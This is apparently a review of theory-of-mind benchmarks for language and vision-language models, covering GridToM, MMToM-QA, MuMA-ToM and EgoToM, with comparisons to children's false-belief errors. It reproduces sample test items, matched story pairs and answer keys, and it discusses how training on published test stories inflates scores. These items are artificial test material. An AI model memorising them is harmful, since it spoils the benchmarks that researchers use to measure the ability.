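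On the worst of 18 story types for each model, GPT-4o scored 9% and the open model Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%, after a search designed to find bad cases. On the easiest types, both models scored about 75%. In a random sample of belief questions from the stories selected against each model, GPT-4o got 61% right and Llama 57%. The low scores show that it is easy to find failures, but they are little evidence of how common failures are in ordinary stories. The stories were fair, since a human check of 100 questions confirmed the program's answers on 99.

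About half of the questions had the same answer whichever character they were about, so a model could answer them without separating one person's beliefs from another's. The models did even worse on these, with GPT-4o getting 37% right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' beliefs differed. Many of the errors therefore came from losing track of where things were, which would make a model fail this test however well it could reason about beliefs.

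### When test stories become training data

Ullman declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories, reasoning that developers could train a model on its output until the model passed, without anyone learning what it had understood. In the paper, Ullman even apologises to future researchers for the examples it includes.

Two training studies support this worry. Sclar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their own stories, and its score on ToMi, a widely used set of computer-written Sally-Anne stories from 2019, rose from 68% to 95%. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with only half a billion parameters on 3,200 questions, none of which went beyond third-order belief. After learning only from the correct answers, it scored 88% on fourth-order questions,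 compared with 46% for GPT-4o.

Lu and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers and leaving them to write their own reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to track the characters' beliefs in writing, but the smaller ones mostly stopped writing out their reasoning. One smaller model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on a test that mixed questions of different orders rose from 41% to 79%. It could have been tracking beliefs without writing them down, but it is at least as likely that it learned a rule that fits the way these stories are built, and we can't tell which from the score.

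Published test stories can also end up in training data by accident. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false-belief tests. However, Keller and Eisenmann report criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen the test material in training. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *XToM*, checked several models and found that some could reproduce patterns from ToMi stories, or even whole items.

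Using new test stories prevents a model from relying on memorised ones. Kosinski had the stories written by an assistant who didn't know what the study was about. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) searched the OLMo models' public training data to make sure it didn't contain their test stories. Neither measure shows whether a model is following a story template. Testing for that requires versions in which the usual template gives the wrong answer, such as true-belief controls and the transparent bag.

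### Adults slip too, and what language statistics explain

Adults also make mistakes on these stories, which a critic who treats one failure as decisive has to take into account. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 613 adults to change-of-location stories. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which varied in whether the character saw the move, how the last sentence referred to the character's belief, and which place the story mentioned first. Each adult read one version, and 82.7% of the answers were correct. Adults found the true-belief versions slightly harder than the false-belief ones.

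This weakens Ullman's multiplication argument somewhat, because a person can have theory of mind and still get a simple item wrong. But none of these adults read the transparent-bag story, and they were wrong only 17% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4 on that story. Inattention could explain the adults' occasional errors, but a model that gives the same wrong answer on most items seems to be following a rule.

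Trott and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each passage, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places. In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, barely better than guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The largest model in the main analysis had about 32 billion parameters, so these are not the models most people use in late 2026.

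The study mainly aimed to find out how much of the adults' performance could come from language alone. These models learned from text, so if their probabilities had fully predicted the adults' answers, the statistics of language would have been enough to explain them. But for all 41 models, knowing whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction even after accounting for the model's probabilities. The model closest to people explained 26% of the variation in adults' answers from passage to passage.

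Language statistics explained one bias much better. Adults were more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence read "John thinks the book is in the..." than when it read "John looks for the book in the...", and the models showed the same bias to a similar degree. One explanation is that we tend to say "John thinks it's in the box" when we suspect it isn't, since we would more naturally say "John knows" if we knew he was right. A model could learn from ordinary text that "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief.

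Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran 17 open-weight models on the same passages and found that the word "thinks" improved their answers on false-belief stories but made them worse on true-belief ones. Larger models also did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. Training to follow instructions reduced the effect of "thinks", while further training for step-by-step reasoning increased it. A tester who asked only false-belief questions, and used the word "thinks", would see scores rise steadily with model size, but part of that rise would come from a growing tendency to assume that characters are wrong.

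The models may still take into account what the character saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that a real ability to reason about beliefs could exist alongside the bias, which would sometimes help and sometimes hinder it. Rivière and Jones add that false-belief items without a verb like "thinks" are the most useful for detecting such an ability, and that the models improved most on these items with further training after their initial training on text.

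### Higher orders, and a reversal of the order in children

The stories so far mostly concern first-order belief. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote seven short stories about everyday social life and asked whether statements about the characters' mental states were true or false. They count the reader's own state of mind as one level, so their "order 2" is first-order belief in this report, whose numbering the table uses.

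| Order of belief | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Second | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Third | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Fourth | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| Fifth | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM, both from 2023 or earlier, scored close to the adults overall. Street and colleagues say that GPT-4 exceeded adults on the highest order, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there were only 14 statements at each order. The adults were significantly better on fourth-order statements. The adults' scores come from a majority vote on each statement, which removes many individual mistakes, so they are higher than a typical adult's would be.

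The results are decent evidence that these models could follow deeply nested sentences about minds, but weaker evidence about false belief. The stories have no matched true-belief versions, and the design doesn't guarantee that a second-order statement has a different answer from the simpler first-order one. Keller and Eisenmann describe earlier work by van Duijn and colleagues in which GPT-4 passed the standard second-order Sally-Anne story, but large models did not always pass reworded versions.

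Chan and colleagues translated existing tests into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and gave ten models both the translations and the English originals. On the conversation-based part, most models were more accurate on second-order false-belief questions than on first-order ones in all five languages, the reverse of the pattern in children.

Second-order reasoning includes first-order reasoning, so a model that uses it to answer second-order questions should also do well on comparable first-order ones. When a model scores higher on the second-order questions, it probably reached some of those answers in another way. Models may avoid children's trouble with memory because the whole conversation stays available to them while they answer. That could explain why second-order questions are no harder for them, but not why they would be easier.

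The bias with "thinks" is a good candidate for that route. A second-order question often contains two verbs of belief, and if each one biases the model towards the mistaken answer, the model will do better on false-belief items without any nested reasoning. Another candidate is a pattern in the stories, like the "fridge if Sally ever left" rule that fits the stories of Nematzadeh and colleagues. Second-order true-belief controls would help separate these explanations, since a bias towards mistaken answers would lower the score on them. Rewording the questions to ask where Anne expects Sally to go would also help.

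The reversal doesn't appear in every test either. In Street and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored slightly lower on second-order statements than on first-order ones, and GPT-4o scored 69% on the mixed-order test used by Lu and colleagues but 46% on their fourth-order questions. This suggests that the reversal depends more on particular sets of questions than on how language models handle belief in general.

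### When the caption tells the story

All of these habits can carry over to a vision-language model. Suppose we turn the popcorn story into a picture and add a caption saying that Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. A model that has learned the template could pass by answering "chocolate" from the caption alone, without using the picture to determine whether the bag is made of paper or clear plastic.

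A text-only condition like the one in GridToM is the obvious control. A more demanding control keeps the caption the same and changes only the picture. The right answer is "chocolate" if the bag is paper and "popcorn" if it is transparent. A model that answers from the caption will give the same answer both times, so its joint score on such pairs will be zero even if it knows the story well. It would also help to ask each question in two forms, about what Sam thinks and about what she will do, because a model that changes its answer with the verb is responding to the wording rather than the picture.

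## GridToM: the same test in video, in text and in both

GridToM presents each false-belief story as a video, as text, or as both. Comparing a model's answers across the three formats shows how much it relies on the text and how much on the video. Li and colleagues, who published the test in 2025, also gave every story a true-belief control.

### How the stories are built

The stories take place on 27 maps, each a 10 × 7 grid with three coloured rooms and two triangles. For each map, Li and colleagues used two sets of starting positions, two sets of starting directions and six sequences of rooms for the triangles to enter, which makes 648 stories in total (27 × 2 × 2 × 6). A program produced each story twice, once with a door left open and once with it shut. The resulting 1,296 videos each have their own written description.

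The models answered questions about 500 of the 648 pairs. Li and colleagues kept the other 148 for experiments on the models' internal activity. They set the temperature to zero, so that each model gave its most likely answer instead of sampling one at random. Twelve people aged 23 to 32 also took the test, each answering questions about 100 randomly assigned samples.

### One matched pair

Li and colleagues print one pair in full, the one described earlier, in which the white triangle moves from the red room to the purple room after the yellow triangle has gone into the green room. The question is whether the yellow triangle believes the white one "should be in" the red room or the purple room at the end. The right answer is red if the yellow triangle shut its door and purple if it left the door open, so the two answers differ, as they should.

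The two written descriptions differ only in whether the yellow triangle shut the green door and can't see outside, or left it open and can see everything. A model that has only the video must notice whether that door, which takes up one of the grid's 70 squares, is open or shut, and work out what the yellow triangle can see.

### The second-order stories

For second-order belief, the question is where the white triangle believes the yellow one thinks it is. As the white triangle leaves the red room, it sees whether the green door is open or shut. In the false-belief stories, the yellow triangle moves the door at that very moment and the white triangle doesn't notice. The four stories in the paper's appendix work like this:

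| What the white triangle sees | What the yellow triangle does | Where white is | Where yellow thinks white is | Where white thinks yellow thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | Leaves it open | Purple | Purple | Purple |
| Door shut | Leaves it shut | Purple | Red | Red |
| Door shut | Opens it and sees white leave | Purple | Purple | Red |
| Door open | Shuts it and misses white leaving | Purple | Red | Purple |

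The first two rows are the true-belief stories, in which the white triangle is right about what the yellow one thinks. The appendix appears to swap the answers to these two, giving "red" for the open door and "purple" for the shut one. Human participants scored 99.9% on this type of item, so the error is probably in the printed example, not the answer key.

This set is better than many of the second-order stories discussed earlier, because the first-order answer is wrong in both false-belief rows. A model that always gave the first-order answer, as most of the mistaken five- and six-year-olds did in the study by Arslan and colleagues, would score 100% on the true-belief stories and 0% on the false-belief ones. A model that always named the red room would get one story of each type right. But a model could get all four right with a shortcut, by answering "red" if the white triangle saw a shut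 door and "purple" if it saw an open one.

### The scores

Li and colleagues tested five vision-language models with video and seven models with text alone. The table shows scores for GPT-4o, ByteDance's Doubao models and humans. GPT-4o's scores all come from the same model, but Doubao's text-only scores come from a language model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, and its other scores from Doubao-1.5-vision-pro. Differences between Doubao's text-only scores and its other scores could therefore reflect the change of model as well as the change of condition.

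| Condition | Who answered | First-order false belief | First-order true belief | First-order joint | Second-order false belief | Second-order true belief | Second-order joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Humans | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Combined | GPT-4o | 100% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 47.3% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Combined | Doubao | 100% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 45.2% | 50.0% | 17.1% |
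| Video-only | Humans | 99.8% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 99.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Video-only | GPT-4o | 30.4% | 69.6% | 5.6% | 37.8% | 49.2% | 3.4% |
| Video-only | Doubao | 55.8% | 46.6% | 7.2% | 42.0% | 50.6% | 1.1% |
| Text-only | Humans | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Text-only | GPT-4o | 100% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 72.3% | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| Text-only | Doubao | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 50.9% |

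In the combined condition, GPT-4o and Doubao matched adults on first-order false-belief items. But GPT-4o named the first room on every false-belief item and on almost 94% of the true-belief controls, even though the description said that the yellow triangle could see everything.

GPT-4o did better on the controls with text alone (14.2%) than with text and video (6.2%). The combined condition includes all the text from the text-only one, so missing information doesn't explain the model's lower score there.

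### What the video-only scores add up to

In the video-only condition, GPT-4o scored 69.6% on true-belief items and 30.4% on false-belief items. Naming the last room is correct on true-belief items and wrong on false-belief items. So GPT-4o named the last room on 69.6% of the true-belief items and, assuming it always picked one of the two rooms, on 69.6% of the false-belief items too. Overall, it was no more likely to name the last room when the yellow triangle could see the move than when it couldn't, so its higher true-belief score doesn't show that it understood true beliefs better than false ones.

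With the joint score of 5.6%, we can reconstruct what happened in all 500 pairs:

| GPT-4o's answers to a matched pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Last room both times | 320 | 64.0% |
| First room both times | 124 | 24.8% |
| Changed its answer, both right | 28 | 5.6% |
| Changed its answer, both wrong | 28 | 5.6% |

The model gave the same answer to both versions in 88.8% of pairs. When its answer changed, it was as likely to change in the wrong direction as in the right one. This strongly suggests that the door made no difference to its answers.

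Independent guessing would have given a joint score of 25%. GPT-4o scored far below that because the two videos in a pair are nearly identical, and a model at temperature zero usually gives nearly identical inputs the same answer. The low score doesn't mean that GPT-4o was worse than chance at judging beliefs.

The same arithmetic works for any model. Let *r* be the share of pairs with both answers right and *w* the share with both wrong. Then:

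true-belief score + false-belief score − 100% = *r* − *w*

A result near zero means the door had no overall effect on the model's answers. In the video-only condition, the result ranges from −1.0 to +2.4 points for the five vision-language models, compared with 84.4 points for humans. So none of the five models showed any real sign of using the door when given only the frames.

Results are a little better in the combined condition. GPT-4o's result is only 6.2 points, but all 31 of its changed answers were in the right direction, which is hard to attribute to chance. Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 97.0% on false belief, 26.6% on true belief and 23.6% jointly. The joint score is close to what guessing would produce, but a guesser would also get both answers wrong in about a quarter of pairs, and Qwen2-VL never did. It therefore used the information about the door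 in nearly a quarter of the pairs and named the first room both times in most of the rest.

The second-order scores are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues don't say which true-belief story they paired with which false-belief story. GPT-4o's 50.0% on true belief, in both the combined and text-only conditions, may not come from guessing either. If half the items have an open door and half a shut one, a model that always answers "red" would score exactly 50%. Neither GPT-4o nor Doubao stopped at first-order reasoning in the combined condition, since that would have produced a high true-belief score and a very low false-belief one.

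### Why did the models keep naming the first room?

Li and colleagues think the models had learned patterns from false-belief stories and applied them where they didn't fit. The text-only results are the best evidence for this. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, scored 100% on false belief and 0% on true belief, although the description said that the yellow triangle could see. That looks like the mistake GPT-4 made with the transparent bag, when it gave the usual answer to such stories despite a plain statement that the character could see.

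GPT-4o and some other vision-language models did better on true-belief items when the text was removed. But while GPT-4o's true-belief score rose from 6.2% to 69.6%, its false-belief score fell from 100% to 30.4%, so it had only switched from mostly naming the first room to mostly naming the last. This suggests that the written story triggers the habit of naming the first room, not that the model reasons better from pictures.

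The habit isn't universal, since DeepSeek-V3 got 84.4% of the text-only controls right and Doubao got all of them. Showing that the habit comes from stories seen in training would require searching the training data, or rewriting the descriptions so they no longer resemble a Sally-Anne story and seeing whether the error goes away.

Other explanations matter more for the video-only scores, including the fact that the models received only seven frames. In the printed example's 36-frame video, the yellow triangle has entered the green room by about the nineteenth frame. The door then stays open or shut until the end, so several of the seven frames should show which. Missing frames are a more serious worry for the second-order false-belief stories, which depend on a door moving at the exact moment the white triangle looks at it.

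A model may also have the right frame and still misread whether a door is open. The scene questions covered the triangles and their movements, but not the doors. Without a question such as "Is the green door open?", we can't tell whether a model failed to detect the door's state or detected it but didn't use it. This is probably the biggest gap in the video-only test.

In GridToM, an open door also lets a triangle see everything outside its room. In a real house, somebody in one room can't see every other doorway just because their own door is open. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in the human true-belief score, from 99.9% to 84.6%, to this conflict with physical intuition. They explained the rules to the participants, including that closed doors block the view, but don't mention doing so for the models. A viewer who decides that the yellow triangle couldn't have seen round the corner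 is reasoning sensibly but is marked wrong, so we shouldn't expect even a very good model to reach 100% from the video alone. But this conflict can't explain the errors in the other two conditions, where the description states the rule outright.

The wording of the question could also push models towards the first room. "Should be in" can mean where the white triangle is supposed to be, and "believe" may lead models to expect a mistake, much as "thinks" did for the models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested. But GPT-4o leaned towards the last room in the video-only condition, so the wording can't be enough by itself and at most adds to the effect of the written story.

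### Children who pass the false-belief task and fail the control

Some children make the same error as GPT-4o. Children under four usually pass true-belief tasks and fail false-belief ones. From about four, many pass false-belief tasks but fail true-belief ones, saying that a character who watched the object move will look in the old place. They don't pass both until they are about eight to ten, so a graph of true-belief scores against age is U-shaped.

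Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues (2010), in *True or False*, predicted this curve and found it in two different true-belief tasks. Their explanation is that four- and five-year-olds don't yet understand beliefs and use a simpler method, which they call perceptual access reasoning. It has two steps:

1. Someone who sees an object knows where it is, and someone who doesn't see it doesn't know.
2. Someone who knows will act correctly, and someone who doesn't know will act wrongly.

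In the ordinary Sally-Anne story, a child can reason that Sally doesn't see the marble, so she will go to the wrong place. There are only two places, so the wrong one must be the basket. The child then gets the right answer without working out what Sally believes.

Perceptual access reasoning gives the wrong answer in many true-belief tasks because of how researchers build them. To keep the true-belief and false-belief versions alike, they often have the character watch the move, go out and come back. When she returns, she can't see the object inside its container. A child using this reasoning judges afresh from what the character can see now, concludes that she doesn't know where the object is, and predicts that she will look in the wrong place.

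Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues offer a rival explanation, the pragmatic account, which holds that four-year-olds understand beliefs but find the true-belief question confusing. Everyone has just watched the object move, so the answer is obvious, and people rarely ask what somebody believes unless the person might be mistaken. The child therefore suspects a catch and looks for another answer. In support, Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür found that children had no trouble when the test used no words, or when the experimenter warned them that a "baby question" was coming.

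Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two accounts against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. In their story, a cat watches a flower being moved from one box to another. They varied two things independently:

- **Features that should trigger perceptual access reasoning.** In some versions the cat left and came back after the move, the experimenter gave no reminder that it had seen the move, and the question asked where it would look *first*.
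- **How trivial the question was.** In some versions a cow missed the move, and children had to answer for both animals, which gives the question about the cat a point.

The main analysis covered the 117 children who had passed an ordinary false-belief task. With the triggers present and no cow, they got 20% of the true-belief questions right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the triggers or adding the cow brought them above chance.

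The version with both the triggers and the cow matters most because the accounts predict different results for it. A child who relied on perceptual access reasoning would give the same answer for both animals, since neither can see the flower at the end, and so would get one question wrong. The pragmatic account predicts that children will get both right. They did so clearly more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

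William Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children had produced this result. In a reanalysis of the same condition, children aged about seven and a half averaged 90% on the true-belief questions, while those about four and a half averaged 55%, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answered that Fabricius's younger group included many children who had failed the first false-belief task. Among those who had passed it, every age group got at least 75% of the true-belief questions right.

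That reply is fair, since the puzzle is about children who pass false-belief tasks. But dividing 117 children among four versions and four age groups leaves only about seven in each group, and Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge that they hadn't specified this analysis clearly enough in advance. They also allow for a compromise in which children understand beliefs by four but sometimes fall back on the simpler method. The pragmatic account seems better supported so far, at least compared with the strong claim that children this young cannot attribute beliefs at all.

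### Do the two accounts fit the models?

Perceptual access reasoning would give the right answer to every first-order item in GridToM. When the green door is open, nothing interrupts the yellow triangle's view, so it knows where the white one is. When the door is shut, a model reasoning this way would conclude that the yellow triangle doesn't know and will therefore be wrong, and the only wrong option is the red room. GPT-4o's errors on the true-belief control therefore can't come from consistent use of this method.

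A simple shortcut could produce Doubao's perfect text-only score. The description states whether the yellow triangle can see, so a model only has to answer with the true location for "can see" and the other location for "cannot see". A designer could rule this out by adding another room and offering more than one wrong answer, because a model using the shortcut could tell that the yellow triangle will be wrong but not which wrong room it will name.

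The pragmatic account fits GPT-4o's errors better. A model trained on what people write could learn that questions about someone's belief usually come up when the belief is mistaken. The evidence for a hidden ability in children, though, is that they succeed once the question makes sense, and GridToM has no version with such a question. It would be easy to make one by adding a third triangle, so that one onlooker's door is open and another's is shut, and asking about both. Getting both right would be much stronger evidence that a model is like the children than naming the first room both times.

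### Newer models

The models in these results all date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind the systems available in December 2026. There seems to be no published rerun of GridToM on later models. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, tested newer models but used other sets of videos. The GridToM scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, though they illustrate well how a model can pass a false-belief test without tracking what anyone saw.

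Results from other tests suggest that the pattern won't simply carry over. *VB* (2026) tests whether models can tell who can see what in images. In the part that covers several people or second-order reasoning, GPT-4o answered 20 of 21 questions correctly, while GPT-5 got 86% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 67%. The ranking means little with so few questions, but GPT-4o got 95% here and about 5% jointly on another visual test, so neither score measures a single level of ability.

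The bias towards false belief can also reverse. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could act in ways that gave other people particular true or false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about six times higher for true beliefs, which people also found easier. Creating a belief is a different task from predicting one, so this result doesn't show that Claude would pass GridToM's controls.

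Second-order belief is still difficult for much newer models, at least in text. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) checked each of its questions to make sure a simpler, lower-order answer wouldn't be enough. When the models answered directly, GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% on first-order questions to 62.0% on second-order ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 33.0%. The models didn't have to find doors in a frame, so a visual version could well be harder.

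## Belief questions about household and first-person video

In a Sally-Anne story, the solver learns what Sally missed and has to predict what she will do. In tests based on everyday video, the solver instead watches what someone does and has to infer what they believe and want.

### Working backwards from an action

Suppose Charles walks past the fridge without opening it and heads for a cabinet. If he wants salmon, he presumably thinks there isn't any in the fridge. If he wants a wine glass, we learn very little from his route about where he thinks the salmon is. An observer therefore has to consider the goal and the belief together, which Bayes' rule does in one line:

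P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

A combination of goal and belief is more probable the better it predicts the action, and the more probable it was to begin with. Suppose the four combinations below start out equally likely. Suppose also that Charles would walk past the fridge 10% of the time if he wanted salmon and thought it was in there, and 80% of the time otherwise.

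| What he wants | Where he thinks the salmon is | Chance that he walks past | Probability once we see him walk past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | In the fridge | 10% | 4% |
| Salmon | Somewhere else | 80% | 32% |
| Wine glass | In the fridge | 80% | 32% |
| Wine glass | Somewhere else | 80% | 32% |

Seeing a man walk past the fridge only lowers the probability that he thinks the salmon is in it from 50% to 36%. If we also know that he wants salmon, the probability drops to 11% (4 out of 36). Likewise, if we know he thinks the salmon is in the fridge, the probability that he wants it is 11%. This is why test designers often state the goal and ask about the belief, or the other way round.

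### Searching a simulated flat

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, generated 600 two-option questions about people looking for things in simulated flats. Each question comes with a video clip and a text that lists what is in each room and what the person does. Half of the questions are about belief, with 100 of each of these types:

- **True belief.** The person is about to open a container, and the object is inside.
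- **False belief.** The person is about to open a container, and the object isn't inside. For example, Jennifer approaches a cabinet that holds crisps, a remote control and a bottle of wine. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, the expected answer is that she thinks there is one in the cabinet.
- **Container passed by.** The person has walked past a container, is still searching and hasn't gone back to it. If Charles wants salmon, he presumably thinks there is none in the fridge he passed.

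The other half of the questions are about goals. In one type, somebody opens a container and closes it without taking anything, so they probably want something that isn't in it.

The table compares people, OpenAI's GPT-4 models and BIP-ALM, a method that Jin and colleagues built around Bayes' rule. GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images as input.

| Condition | Who answered | True belief | False belief | Container passed by | Goals |
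|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Humans | 95.8% | 96.7% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Combined | GPT-4V | 94.0% | 13.0% | 59.0% | 34.7% |
| Combined | BIP-ALM | 88.0% | 68.0% | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| Text-only | Humans | 96.0% | 95.8% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Text-only | GPT-4 | 97.0% | 12.0% | 77.0% | 34.0% |
| Text-only | BIP-ALM | 89.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 58.7% |
| Video-only | Humans | 69.1% | 64.3% | 86.4% | 64.6% |
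| Video-only | GPT-4V | 64.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Video-only | BIP-ALM | 69.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 58.3% |

In the combined condition, GPT-4V's answer matched the container's real contents on 94% of the true-belief items and 87% of the false-belief items. Three-year-olds also make the mistake of giving the real contents on false-belief questions. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in GridToM's combined condition.

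These items differ from the Sally-Anne test, where Sally has a false belief because she missed an event. Jennifer has simply never looked in the cabinet. She may think a cupcake is unlikely to be there and be checking everywhere to be safe. "Thinks there might be a cupcake" would be a fairer description of her state of mind, though people easily chose the expected answer as the more likely of the two.

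The true-belief items also don't work as controls the way GridToM's do, because the right answer is "thinks there is one inside" for both types. A solver could get all 300 belief questions right just by assuming that people expect to find what they want in the container they are about to open, and not in one they have passed. This is a sensible inference from action to belief, but it doesn't require any record of what the person has seen. The false-belief items mainly detect solvers that report what is actually in the container instead of what the person believes.

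BIP-ALM does the calculation from the Charles example. It turns the video and text into a list of facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and turns each answer option into a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief. A small language model then estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each hypothesis, and the method picks the hypothesis that makes them more likely. In one item, Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open a microwave that holds only cupcakes and a plate. The method estimated that this action was 1.82 times as likely if she thought there was a glass inside as if she thought there wasn't, so it correctly answered that she thought there was.

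The structure of BIP-ALM contributes a lot to its score. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions by itself, but 61.0% inside BIP-ALM even before Jin and colleagues trained it on examples of household behaviour. But the researchers built the theory of mind into the procedure, so BIP-ALM's score doesn't show that GPT-J had a theory of mind. They also gave BIP-ALM the correct outlines of the objects and the person's correct pose in each frame, so it skipped some of the work that GPT-4V had to do.

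### What one person thinks another wants

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts two people in the same kind of simulated home. It has 225 interactions and 900 three-option questions. The questions are split equally between what a person believes about the world, whether that person is trying to help or hinder the other, and what that person believes the other wants.

In an example of the last type, the text says that David carried a book to the desk in the bedroom. The video then shows Sarah moving it to the coffee table. The right answer is that she believed David wanted it there and moved it to help him. The item is second-order in form because Sarah has a belief about David's mind. But her belief is about his goal, not his beliefs, so the solver doesn't have to work out what Sarah thinks David knows. Sarah is wrong about David's goal in half of these items, so always answering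 with his real goal won't work.

The preprint version, *MuMA-ToM* (2024), reports these scores, where guessing would give about 33%:

| Who answered | Belief about the world | Helping or hindering | Belief about the other's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 93.6% | 37.2% | 27.5% |
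| LIMP | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% |

Most of the models could answer belief questions when the person was trying to help, but not when the person was trying to hinder. We would expect this from a model that assumes people say what they believe. LLaVA, an open model, came close to humans on beliefs about the world but did worse than guessing on beliefs about goals, so a high score on the first type is weak evidence of ability on the second.

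The models also often failed to recognise small or hidden objects. To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave GPT-4o a correct list of everybody's actions. Its overall score rose only from 50.6% with the original material to 53.2%, so misreading the video explains very little of GPT-4o's failure.

LIMP, the researchers' own method, also uses GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro first describes what happens in the video, and GPT-4o combines this with the text. For each answer option, GPT-4o then estimates how likely the person's words and actions would be if that option were true. LIMP scored 76.6% overall, but only 55.3% without this last step. *MuMA-ToM* attributes the difference to language models being much better at writing what a liar would say than at recognising a lie. GPT-4o seems to have had a good deal of information about how people behave that it did not use when answering the questions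 directly.

### How much can be answered without watching

People don't need the video to answer MMToM-QA's true- and false-belief questions. With only the text, they scored 96% on both types, about the same as with the video. The video mattered more for questions involving containers that the person in the video passes (100% with it, 81% without) and for questions about goals (89% and 74%), because the text doesn't always mention what the person walks past.

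Some of MuMA-ToM's questions need even less. The options in the book example are, in short:

1. Sarah believed the book was already where David wanted it, and moved it to the coffee table to help him.
2. She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it to hinder him.
3. She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it to help him.

Only the third option makes sense, so a reader can choose it without the text or the video. In another printed example, Mary tells John that the beer is on the coffee table. The question is where she is *least* likely to believe it is if she is trying to hinder him. The answer has to be the coffee table, whatever John finds there. The video matters in a third example, where Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet and the viewer has to see that he finds nothing. Running models on the questions alone would show how many of the other items can be answered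 without the text or the video.

Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind GridToM, ran this kind of check before settling on their questions for *EgoToM*. EgoToM uses real first-person recordings of activities like sewing, farm work and repairs. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read a written narration of a whole clip, picked a moment in it, and wrote down the camera wearer's goal, next actions and the belief that led to those actions. To produce wrong options, it read only the narration up to that moment and suggested plausible alternatives.

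The researchers then gave the questions to GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B three times each, with the options reordered and no information about the video. They removed any question that either model got right all three times. Of the belief questions generated from about 6,400 clips, around 1,200 remained. If each clip supplied one belief question, at least one of the models could reliably answer roughly four in five of them without any information about the video. One likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the right answers knowing what happened next and the wrong ones without knowing it, which may have left a recognisable difference in wording.

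A human check left 334 questions about beliefs, 351 about goals and 354 about actions. Guessing would score 33% on the goal questions and 25% on the belief and action questions. Liu and colleagues report the following scores from video alone, before any steering of the models.

| Who answered | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, last 30 seconds | 88% | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 46.7% | 40.1% |
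| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 45% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |

GPT-4o's belief score is below chance, which may be partly due to the screening. The screening removed the questions whose answers matched what two language models expected, so the remaining ones are unusually hard for any model with similar expectations.

The human scores come from only four people, who did no better with 30 seconds of video than with 5 seconds. Some clips run slightly too long and show the start of the next action, which may have helped people more than models. Even so, a 25-point gap on belief questions is too large to dismiss.

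Language models also scored high when given written narrations, but a single frame was more useful than a single line of narration, so the pictures do add something. In one clip, the last frame shows the wearer reaching for some scissors, which the narration leaves out. But EgoToM isn't a false-belief test, because nothing in its design makes the wearer's belief false. For example, someone who has just checked a lawn mower's oil tank believes that there is enough oil, and there is, so a model could answer correctly by judging the state of the mower. The wearers also didn't report what they believed. The answer key consists of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of their behaviour, which the researchers checked for plausibility.

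### What the person could see or hear

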